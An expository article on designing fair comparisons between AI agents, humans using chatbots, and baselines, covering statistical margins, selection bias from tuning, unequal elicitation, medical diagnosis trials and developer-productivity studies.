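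The tasks contribute most to the margin, and whether to include them in the calculation depends on what the study is meant to establish. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. An employer who has only these 20 programs to speed up needs a result for those programs alone, so the task term drops out and the margin falls to about 12 points, or about 10 with 50 agent runs per task. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about programming in general has to keep the term. With a single task, that term alone would give a margin of 48 points, however many people and runs the study included.

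The variances in this example are invented, and real ones differ from task to task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate them with a version of the mixed model. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions. On word problems about tables of penguins, the models were relatively consistent on each question, but their performance varied more from one question to another. On logical fallacies it was the other way round. Repeated runs would therefore do more to make the fallacy score precise, and additional questions would do more for the penguin score. Researchers can run a small pilot to see which case is closer to theirs before they recruit everyone.

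### One side's best against the other's average

A fair comparison also requires both arms to report the same statistic. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tested whether agents could replicate machine learning papers from scratch, and compared them with eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field. The human baseline covered four of the benchmark's 20 papers. Three people independently attempted each of the four, and the researchers assigned each person to the papers that person was most confident about.

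Participants had a GPU and could choose whether to use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so this arm mixes the human-alone and human-with-chatbot conditions. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and recorded their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, Starace and colleagues graded the three attempts on each of the four papers and extended only the best one. One of the extended attempts ended after 24 hours, which left three papers for the main comparison.

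On those three papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours. OpenAI's o1, which Starace and colleagues ran for up to 36 hours, scored 26.6%. The human figure comes from the best of three attempts, while the o1 figure is an average over three runs. The 14.8-point lead therefore includes both any real advantage the experts had and the effect of counting only their best attempts.

The published scores give a rough estimate of how much o1 would have gained if only its best run on each paper had counted. In a separate set of 12-hour runs on all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4%. Counting only the best run on each paper raises this by 5.4 points, to 29.8%. On one paper, its three runs scored 21%, 0% and 29%. The same gain in the main comparison would have cut the experts' lead from 14.8 points to about 9. The best human attempts would probably still have beaten the best o1 runs, but that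 comparison covered only three papers, too few to say much about other research.

The average expert's score is harder to estimate, because Starace and colleagues don't report it. If attempts at the same paper followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would be about 8.5 points above the average. The average expert would then have scored about 33%, only 6 points more than o1. With a standard deviation of about 17 points, that lead would disappear. Human attempts could easily vary that much, since they depend on who makes them as well as on luck.

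Starace and colleagues call the best of three attempts an "expert" score, which is a sensible measure of what skilled people can achieve. The average is more relevant to an employer who will give the job to one person. The researchers had already graded all the attempts after the first week, so they could have compared the averages then without asking anyone to work longer.

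## How does a comparison system end up under-tuned?

A comparison is unfair if the researchers spent three months improving one arm and an afternoon setting up the other, even if they report averages for both. The second arm is under-tuned because it received less elicitation than the first. This can happen even when the researchers are careful and honest.

A hypothetical team builds an agent to speed up slow programs. In the first week, the agent cuts running time by 35% on average. The team reads the logs, sees that the agent never turns on the compiler's optimisation settings, and adds a line to the prompt. Later it finds that long error messages crowd out the task description, so it changes the scaffold to shorten them. After three months of similar fixes, the agent cuts running time by 55%. For comparison, the team then gives some programmers an ordinary chat window, and they cut running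 time by 45%. The team reports the chatbot's failures as results instead of trying to fix them, as it did with its own agent. Long error messages may also confuse the chatbot, but nobody checks.

The agent would have lost this comparison by 10 points in the first week. Tuning has since improved it by 20 points, so it now wins by 10, but the comparison system received no tuning. The team knows which of the agent's settings matter but may not know what the comparison system's settings do. Tuning that system would also cost money, and any improvement would make the team's own result look worse.

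### Old methods that caught up

Machine learning researchers have repeatedly found weak baselines by going back and tuning them. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) ran the same kind of automated search for good settings on the LSTM (a neural network design from the 1990s) and two newer designs. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On a standard set of newspaper text, the newer designs had published scores of 65.4 and 62.4, while a well-known LSTM from 2014 had scored 78.4. After the search, an LSTM reached 58.3, and the newer designs also improved but stayed behind it.

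*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared seven designs of image generator, giving each an equally large search for good settings, including 100 random combinations on each dataset. None of the newer designs consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. The measure compared generated images with real ones, with lower scores being better. One newer design scored 30.0 on pictures of faces, compared with 55.0 for the 2014 version, but 20.3 on handwritten digits, compared with 6.8. Testing only on faces could have made the newer design look like a large advance.

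When researchers evaluate an agent, the baseline they neglect can be as simple as calling the model again. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined several elaborate agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The agents reflected on their mistakes, debugged code in stages or searched through many possible solutions. The paper's baseline called the model up to five times, stopping as soon as its program passed the example tests that came with the problem. One version also raised the temperature with each call so that the model would try something different. That version was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, while one of the other agents cost more than 50 times as much to run. Comparing these agents with a single call had credited their designs with gains that repeated calls could produce.

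### Why the best of many configurations looks too good

Tuning raises a reported score by finding better configurations and by selecting ones that scored well on the test by chance.

Suppose a team tries 20 configurations that would each solve 50% of tasks in the long run. It tests each one on about 150 pass-or-fail tasks, which gives a standard error of roughly 4 points. Some configurations will score 46% and others 54% by chance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will score about 57.5% on average, which is 7.5 points above its true rate, while a rival that the team runs only once gets no such advantage.

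| Configurations tried | How much better the best one looks than it is | Chance that it outscores an equally good rival measured once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 83% |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 95% |
| 100 | 10.0 points | 99% |

The last column follows from symmetry. With 20 configurations and one equally good rival, each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the rival wins one time in 21.

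When configurations are tested on the same tasks, as Orcetra's candidates were, their scores share some of the same random error. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the top score among 20 configurations overstates that configuration's performance by 3.7 points instead of 7.5.

A fresh test set removes the bias. The team chooses its winner on one set of tasks, freezes it, and then measures it on new tasks. The winner came first because the old tasks happened to suit it, and that luck doesn't carry over to the new ones, so its expected score is 50% again. Each fresh set works only once, because if the team dislikes the score and tries another configuration on the same tasks, it is selecting on them too, and the bias comes back.

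Real configurations differ in quality. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement error is still 4, the best-scoring of 20 will look about 9 points better than the average configuration. About 6 of those points are luck and 3 are a real improvement. Testing on fresh tasks removes the luck, but the tuning is still unequal, because the rival might also have gained 3 points if somebody had tried 20 versions of it.

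Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied this "winner's curse" in prompt tuning. They used two automatic tuners, with budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, to produce shortlists of prompts for 11 open-weight models. They then scored the shortlists on separate maths and law questions. The highest score on those questions was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuner. Their method repeatedly splits the questions in half, using one half to weight the prompts and the other to measure the result. Its average error was at most 0.2 points.

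Luck explains only part of the overstatement. The reference value is close to an average over the whole shortlist, since a prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. If one prompt really is better than the others, its advantage therefore counts as overstatement. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule closer to ordinary practice, picking the single best prompt on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. The highest-score rule gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this. Selection bias was therefore probably below one point in these experiments, which is enough to reverse a near tie but not a large lead.

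### Four ways to treat a rival

Recent papers treat the systems they compare against quite differently. One approach is to change those systems as little as possible. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of cooperating agents for engineering problems such as scheduling power plants. The paper compares the group on 53 problems with a plain prompt and with three agents that other teams had built for machine learning experiments, data science and mathematical modelling. A solution counted only if it satisfied every mandatory constraint, such as a generator's maximum output. With GPT-4o, EngiAgent produced such solutions for 64% of the problems, and the best rival did so for 8%.

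Zhou and colleagues gave the rivals the same optimisation software and repaired errors that stopped their code from running, but otherwise kept each rival's prompts and recommended settings. They reported computing costs instead of equalising them. These choices are defensible, because rewriting another team's prompts could turn its agent into something else, and a fixed budget could handicap an agent designed to spend more. With GPT-4o, the best rival cost $0.81 and EngiAgent cost $0.51, so higher spending by EngiAgent does not explain the gap.

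The rival systems' settings are a weakness in the comparison because other teams had recommended them for other jobs. EngiAgent's prompts warn about common mistakes in the modelling software and include a checklist that the code has to pass. When Zhou and colleagues cut these prompts to minimal instructions, EngiAgent produced significantly fewer valid solutions. The rival systems had no similar help. The data science agent gave a numerical answer to 62% of the problems but a valid one to only 6%, so a few lines telling it to keep the given data and respect the limits might have helped it considerably.

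Comparing EngiAgent with a simpler version of itself is more informative. The simpler version, which takes the same steps in a fixed order, solved 47% of the problems. Flexible coordination, the paper's main idea, therefore accounts for about 17 of the 57 points by which EngiAgent beat the best rival. The other 40 points reflect some mixture of design, prompts and fit to the task. The policy does suit a buyer who would download a rival and use it without tuning it.

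Another policy fixes the model and the running conditions as well. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a small language model between an agent's main model and its tools. The small model shortens the history the main model sees and blocks commands that look unproductive. Every scaffold compared used the same main model, tasks, sampling settings and execution limits, so a stronger model or a longer run can't explain the results. The standard scaffolds used for comparison ran with official or recommended settings and no further tuning.

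HarnessBridge was tuned considerably. Wang and colleagues trained its small model on 5,405 examples, selected from about 40,000 candidates and drawn from solved tasks in SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks in the comparison. They also tried six settings for how much recent history to leave untouched, and the success rate on that benchmark ranged from 56.4% to 61.3%. The best setting, 50 turns, is the one HarnessBridge used in the comparison on that benchmark with the same main model. Wang and colleagues explain that they chose it based on the typical length of a rival's runs, without looking at HarnessBridge's results. Still, this one setting changed the score by almost 5 points, and the rivals had no similar search for their settings.

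The other benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, is a better test because the small model was not trained on it. HarnessBridge solved 33.7% of its tasks with one main model and 20.2% with another, compared with 30.3% and 19.1% for a standard scaffold called Terminus 2. The benchmark has 89 tasks and each was run once, so HarnessBridge led by three tasks with the first model and one with the second. Elsewhere the paper gives these leads as 11.2 and 8.4 points, which would require much lower scores for Terminus 2 than the results table shows. HarnessBridge also used 47% fewer tokens with one model and 78% fewer with the other, which is much better evidence for it than the difference in success.

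In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) use existing code as the baseline instead of other teams' agents. They gave agents four hours to improve the training code in each of ten research repositories. They then ran the agent's version from scratch for up to 12 hours, and ran the original code on the same hardware with the same time limit and evaluator. The score is 0 for a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 for the original code and 1 for the best possible result. Since the runs differ only in their code, any gain must come from the agent's changes. Comparing against a published score would not have shown this, because the original researchers may have used different hardware or a different test.

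The original code had as much time to run as the agents' submissions, but it was not tuned as much. The agents had four hours to adapt the code to this hardware and this time limit, and nobody did the same for the original. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 122 changed how the model learns, and these averaged 0.226. The other 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things such as hyperparameters, model capacity and the use of the time budget. They averaged 0.126, a little above the original code. The scale somewhat exaggerates this small gain from tuning, because a failed submission can lose at most 0.1 while a successful one can gain up to 0.9. Across the whole experiment, more than two fifths of attempts scored below the original code.

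An automatic tuner given the same four hours would be a useful extra baseline. Chi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent free to edit a training script lost to two standard search algorithms. They sort the submissions by what each one changed, which at least lets readers separate retuning from new ideas.

Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tuned their rivals most generously, in *AgentSSL*. Their agents wrote programs that learn to classify images from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The rivals were six methods designed by people, which Lin and colleagues tuned with the full search that an earlier study had prescribed. This took about 7,629 GPU-hours. The agents used 2,484, of which 828 went on the search and the rest on rerunning every program with different labelled examples. The agents still won in 8 of 12 settings, by up to 21.8 points, and a lack of computing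 is unlikely to explain why the human methods lost.

The human methods may have lost partly because they had fewer attempts. The experiment produced 4,248 trained models on the human side and 12,729 on the agents' side. Lin and colleagues picked each side's best program by its test score, which favors the side with more candidates. They did this openly, to find out how good the best program was. When they instead chose programs by the signals that would be available in practice, accuracy fell by up to 47 points for the agents and up to 43 for the human methods. The 8 wins show that the agents wrote some excellent programs, but a user might not have been able to tell which ones they were.

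### Letting an AI build the baseline

Few researchers want to do the work of tuning a rival method properly, so it is a natural job for an AI. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each introduced a new deep learning method. In each attempt, Claude Opus 5 had to write a single script that performed the same prediction task within 30 minutes, without pretrained models or a GPU. "Simple" refers to these limits, and a script could still train a small neural network.

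Ellington and colleagues measured the strength of each baseline as

(*M*ₐ − *M*₀)/(*M*₁ − *M*₀),

where *M*ₐ is the score of the automatic baseline, *M*₁ the published score of the deep learning method, and *M*₀ the score of a trivial rule such as always guessing the most common answer. If the trivial rule gets 50%, the published method 90% and the baseline 88%, its strength is 38/40, or 95%.

The median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. These figures use the median of up to five attempts per task, so a single lucky attempt doesn't inflate them. About an eighth of the attempts produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. For a third of these papers, half an hour of computing was enough to cast doubt on the claim that the new method predicts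 better. The method may still have other merits, such as being easier to interpret.

Claude couldn't see the test answers, but the experiment leaked the published scores for most tasks, because Ellington and colleagues told Claude to read documentation that stated them. In two longer attempts, Claude used such scores to estimate how well it was doing on the test. Knowing the score to beat can help in the same way as the cycle count that Hume gave Claude in the hiring exercise.

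How much the leak mattered is uncertain. On nine tasks, the mean strength rose from 0.88 with a single 30-minute attempt to 0.96 with five hours of repeated improvement. Only the longer attempts had the documentation containing the scores, so the extra time may not explain the whole increase, which could also be due to chance. In another test on the nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues removed the task descriptions. The median was 0.88 when Claude could read the original paper and 0.82 to 0.83 when it could not, again not a significant difference. The leak therefore probably explains little of the main result. Claude may also have learned about the papers or their data in training, and removing documents can't fix that.

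A study comparing agents with people who use chatbots could have one coding agent tune both arms for the same number of hours. The coding agent could use practice tasks to improve the tested agent's scaffold and the chatbot's standing instructions. The study would need real people to test whether those instructions help chatbot users.

### Equal tuning effort

The agent can be under-tuned as easily as the chatbot. A team that specialises in human studies may spend months on its chat arm and then download a scaffold for the agent. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the model GLM-4.7-Flash solved 6.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks with a scaffold called Terminus-KIRA and 19.1% with Terminus 2, both without further tuning. If people using the same model in a chat window solved 13%, the agent would lose by about six percentage points with Terminus-KIRA and win by about six with Terminus 2. Terminus-KIRA's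 developers built it to improve the performance of frontier models, so its default settings may not suit a smaller one.

A fair rule is to give both arms the same tuning effort, on the same practice tasks, before anyone runs the final test. Let *A*(*E*) and *C*(*E*) be the scores that the agent and people with the chatbot would reach on new tasks after tuning effort *E*. The team in the opening example reported

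*A*(three months) − *C*(one afternoon) = 55 − 45 = 10.

If an agent scores 55% after three months of tuning, and the same work would have raised the chat arm to 52%, the agent's lead at equal effort is 3 points. Researchers rarely have three months for each arm, but they can compare the arms at two or three smaller levels of effort. A lead that shrinks as effort grows may only mean that the leading arm works better before much tuning.

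No single unit captures effort, so researchers should keep a log of four things for each arm:

| What to log | What to include | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations tried | Every prompt, scaffold or setting that received a score, including the failures | A changed word counts as much as a complete redesign |
| Hours | Time people spent reading failures and making changes | An hour from someone who knows the system achieves more |
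| Money | Wages, tokens, hardware and payments to test users | Practice runs cost far more with people than with an agent |
| Access to test items | Who saw the final tasks or scores on them, and how often | A single look can reveal a file format or a score to beat |

These measures can favour opposite sides. In *AgentSSL*, the human methods had three times as many GPU-hours, while the agents had three times as many trained models. If a study can equalise only one unit, hours of skilled work are probably the best choice for comparing an agent with a chatbot, because most improvements come from someone reading failures and working out their cause. With equal budgets, the chat arm would get far fewer practice runs, and with equal numbers of configurations, the team that makes bigger changes at each step would have an advantage. It also helps if the person in charge of the rival system wants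 it to win, such as its developer or a contractor whose pay depends on its score.

The rule covers work done for the study, not the years of engineering already in a commercial scaffold, which no researcher can match for the other arm in a few weeks. A buyer gets that engineering with the product, so a best-available comparison should include it and add only the tuning a buyer would do. In a matched comparison, that engineering makes the effect of autonomy harder to isolate, and testing a second scaffold shows how much the result depends on the scaffold. The practice and interface given to participants are also part of the chat arm's tuning and belong in the same log.

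Access to test items needs a stricter rule than the other three, because effort on one side can't make up for access on the other. If the agent's developers have seen the final tasks, the researchers should replace those tasks. Showing them to the chatbot's developers too would make access equal but inflate both scores by unknown amounts.

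## How can the person with the chatbot be given a fair chance?

Researchers tune an agent by changing its prompts, tools and settings. The equivalent for the human-with-chatbot arm is to recruit people who know the job, let them practise with the chatbot, show them prompts that work, give them a convenient interface and pay them enough to try hard.

The team that spent three months on its agent could do all this for the slow program. It would recruit programmers who speed up scientific software for a living. Each would spend a few hours with the chatbot on practice programs and see some useful prompting techniques, such as asking which parts of the program take the most time before asking for new code. The chat window would accept whole files, so nobody would have to paste in code piece by piece. The team would pay a bonus for every percentage point of running time saved, to give people a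 reason to continue after their first improvement. They could use the chatbot as they do at work, including ignoring it when it doesn't help.

The best evidence on how much such preparation matters comes from medicine, where several teams have tested both people with a chatbot and the model alone. In these experiments, the model alone read a written case and answered it, without the tools or long runs of an agent.

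### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It reports a trial with 50 US physicians at the end of 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders didn't know which group an answer came from.

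The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone answered each case three times and had a median score of 92%.

Much more elicitation went into GPT-4's solo answers than into the physicians' use of it. For the solo answers, the researchers refined a prompt over several versions, following established advice on prompt design, and submitted it with the full case and the questions. The physicians got an account but no training in prompting. Of the 25 in the GPT-4 group, 16 had used the chatbot less than once a month before the trial, and 5 of those had never used it.

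Experience with the chatbot may have mattered. Among physicians who used it more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored about 5 points higher than those without it, while among the rest there was almost no difference. But these subgroups were small, and the 95% interval for the frequent users ran from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 16.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the model's sensitivity to prompts may explain its lead, and that training physicians to write better prompts might help. They deliberately left the physicians untrained, because many health systems were giving staff access to chatbots with little or no training in how to use them. The 76% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what such a health system could expect at the time, but not of what physicians could achieve with GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that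 the trial didn't measure why physicians failed to match the model. Bad prompting is one hypothesis. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

### A better interface and ten hours of training

Several of the same researchers then tried to close the gap in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). They reused the cases and scoring rules with 70 other physicians in the winter of 2024–25. This time, a long system prompt made GPT-4 analyse the case, compare its analysis with the physician's, list the disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. At the start of every session, a facilitator demonstrated how to paste the whole case into the chat. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise.

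A trial in Pakistan instead changed the training that physicians received. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians, half of whom could use a model. LUMS, the lead researcher's university, identifies the model as GPT-4o. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), all the physicians were to have at least ten hours of training in using the model, writing prompts and checking its output.

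| Participants | Preparation | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 US physicians, 2023 | Account only | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| US physicians, 2024–25, answering before the AI | Custom prompt and demonstration | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| US physicians, 2024–25, answering after the AI | Custom prompt and demonstration | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| 58 physicians in Pakistan, 2024–25 | At least 10 hours of training | 43% | 71% | 11.5 points above physicians with AI |

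With the custom version of GPT-4, the gap between physicians using the model and the model alone shrank from 16 points to between 2 and 5, and was no longer statistically significant. The score for the model alone came from only 30 answers, so a moderate gap could still exist. The 2023 figures are medians, while the others are averages.

The model itself had not improved, as its median score when working alone was 89.5% in the later trial, slightly below the earlier 92%. Everett and colleagues therefore attribute the physicians' gains to the way they had adapted the model for collaboration. However, the participants also had more experience with generative AI, which about 39% of them used every week, compared with 12% of the earlier GPT-4 group. The trial had no group with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effects of the custom prompt, the demonstration and the participants' experience.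 Perhaps the gains came simply from showing physicians that they could paste in the whole case.

A smaller gap doesn't mean the physicians added anything. Someone who copied the model's answers would score about as well as the model, and neither group scored higher than that. In the group that answered before seeing the model's analysis, seeing it improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

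The order also affected the model's answers. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of cases to see how often the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the model went first and in 48% when the model had already seen the physician's answers, which it was supposed to disregard. An interface built to help people can therefore make the model less useful to them, so researchers need to test the interface before the main study, as they would test an agent's scaffold.

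The scoring rules may have favoured the model in both US trials. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and only 4 were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A model can fill in every box within seconds, while a physician with about ten minutes per case may leave out evidence that seems obvious. Part of the original 16-point gap may therefore reflect how much each side wrote down. Telling physicians how graders will award the points would be easy, and they might then write more.

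In Pakistan, physicians with the model did far better than those without it, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it (95% interval 5.5 to 17.5). This gap suggests that ten hours of general training does not guarantee that people will get as much from a model as a researcher does with a prepared prompt. Since everyone received the training, the trial doesn't show how much it contributed. The physicians without AI also scored much lower than their US counterparts, which left more room for the model to help.

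How much a chatbot helps also depends on the task, so a null result on one set of cases is weak evidence that people can't use chatbots well. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial that took place at the same three US institutions as the 2023 study, began at almost the same time and also used GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. The 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students, nearly all of whom had used large language models before, diagnosed written cases. Their top diagnosis was correct 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one.

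### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) found a much larger gap. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and imagined being the patient. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that influenced their choice.

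Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, and had GPT-4o play the patient and consult each model.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
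| GPT-4o playing the patient and using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% in every group | Below 44.2% in every group |

People with a model chose the level of care about as well as people without one, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher for people without a model. In this trial, *C* − *H* was therefore negative for naming a condition, even though the model alone almost always named one correctly.

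Averaged over the three models, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when it had the full scenario. People then left the correct condition out of their final answers often enough to lower the score by at least another 34 points. More than half of the total drop therefore occurred after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

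Some people didn't give the model all the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Two people who used GPT-4o for the same case, a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room.

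People also had trouble judging the chatbot's suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than the chatbot at separating right from wrong. Because the scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, someone who copied every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%. The instructions asked for all relevant conditions, but people may have thought a short answer was better. A practice case with feedback could have corrected this.

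The trial did less than it could have to help participants perform at their best. The researchers ran three pilot studies to improve the instructions and interface, but no condition taught people how to describe symptoms or question the chatbot. Each participant was paid £2.25, whereas the physicians in the US trials could earn $100 or more for an hour. People paid £2.25 to imagine an illness may take less care than people who are ill, although real patients may also be frightened or in pain. When testing the models alone, the researchers asked the two questions separately because the models were less likely to follow the multiple-choice format when given both at once.

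### Is the loss real?

These trials may have understated what people can do with a chatbot, because the participants didn't know what to type, had little practice and had little reason to try harder. The US follow-up supports this for physicians, since better preparation removed most of the gap without any improvement in the model.

The other reading is that the loss comes from how people actually use chatbots. They leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, and they can't tell good advice from bad because they lack the knowledge they were asking for. On this view, coaching participants until they match the model would hide the problem the study was supposed to measure.

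*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) supports the second reading with what it calls the "preformulation gap". A model tested alone receives a written case that already includes the relevant facts, whereas a patient has to produce that description first. Doctors normally help by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the referral letter and this conversation were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66. The 94.9% in the UK trial measures performance after someone has collected the facts.

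This also weakens the comparison for anyone choosing between a person with a chatbot and an agent. An agent that replaced the chatbot would not receive a finished case either, and would have to interview the patient. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on conversations with patients and found that, even with prompting, they asked for more information in only about a third of the cases that required it. Part of what looks like people using chatbots poorly is therefore a weakness of the models.

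Designers can change how often a chatbot asks clarifying questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary health chatbot with one built to ask for context. The first reply included a clarifying question in 8.0% of conversations with the ordinary chatbot and 87.7% with the context-seeking one. People found the context-seeking chatbot more helpful, but the comparison measured their satisfaction, not whether they reached the right diagnosis, so it is unknown whether this interface would close the gap for the public as the custom GPT-4 largely did for physicians.

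An experiment could separate the two readings by randomly assigning people to use the same model snapshot with or without good preparation. The prepared group would get the researchers' own prompt as a template, a few practice cases with feedback, the scoring rules and the model's solo score on similar cases, so that they know how far to trust it. Let *C*₀ be the score of unprepared people and *C*₁ that of prepared people. Then

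*A* − *C*₀ = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) + (*A* − *C*₁).

Here *A* is the score of the model alone. The first bracket is the part of the gap that preparation removes, and the second is what remains. With the scores from 2023, *A* − *C*₀ is 92 − 76, or 16 points. Under-tuning would account for 14 of those points if prepared physicians reached 90%, but only 2 if they reached 78%. The lower score would make the claim that the loss is real much stronger.

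For the public, the experiment also needs a condition in which the model interviews a person who has read the scenario and then gives its own answer. If the model's score fell from 95% to 60% in this condition, 35 points of the gap would come from having to extract the facts in conversation, and the interview score would be the fair one to compare with people using the chatbot. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a completed trial that compared AI assistance with an ordinary internet search. The trial can show whether a newer model helps the public, but the description lists no separate condition with better preparation.

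The version for physicians would be fairly cheap. Goh and colleagues calculated that 50 physicians doing four or five cases each would give them more than an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. At the rates they paid, the participants would cost between $5,000 and $10,000 in total.

A hospital that plans to hand out chatbot accounts without training should look at *C*₀, because the loss will occur at the hospital whatever its cause. A matched comparison meant to isolate the effect of autonomy should use *C*₁, or it will count the benefit of the researchers' better prompt as a benefit of autonomy. If a day of training raises scores by 10 points, a buyer should consider paying for it before paying for an agent.

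### Who agrees to take part

Good preparation doesn't help if the people who use AI best stay out of the study. METR ran into this problem with its trials of experienced open-source developers. In the first trial, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The second trial had much the same design, with ten returning developers and 47 new ones. They described more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

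METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because the study was missing certain developers and tasks. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of seven tasks and 8 hours on each of the other three, or 27.5% of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, it can show a saving of only 3.5 hours in 70, or 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that the developer submits.

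The trial had several other problems, which don't all push the result in the same direction:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured benefit of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic users of AI decline to take part | Too low | The people who expect to gain most are missing |
| Developers withhold tasks | Too low | The tasks on which AI should help most are missing |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Too low | Fewer people will give up AI for the lower rate |
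| Developers abandon tasks that they have to do without AI | Probably too low | If they abandon the slowest ones, work without AI looks faster than it is |
| Developers work on something else while an agent runs | Unclear | They may count the other work, or leave out time spent supervising the agent |
| The finished work differs in quality | Unclear | AI may lead to more tests and documentation, or to worse code |
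| Developers choose different kinds of task when they have AI | Unclear | Time saved on a task may differ from the value gained |

METR believes developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing developers and tasks, and that the pay cut probably contributed. Both changed between the trials, so their effects are hard to separate. METR also notes that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may be of most interest. It treats its estimate as a likely lower bound on the benefit.

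The timing problem gets worse as people run more agents at once. If a developer spends an hour supervising three agents on three tasks and records an hour for each, the total comes to three hours instead of one, and AI looks slower than it is. If the developer records only the minutes spent typing instructions, AI looks faster. Screen recordings or a log of which task is open would be better than asking people to remember, though someone would still have to decide how to divide an hour spent watching three agents.

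METR outlined several ways to redesign the research. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Researchers could also set the task themselves, as in METR's later fixed-task pilot, although a set task may suit AI better or worse than ordinary work does. Or they could assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, which reduces the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But more developers may refuse to join, and the trial needs more people because differences between individuals no longer cancel out.

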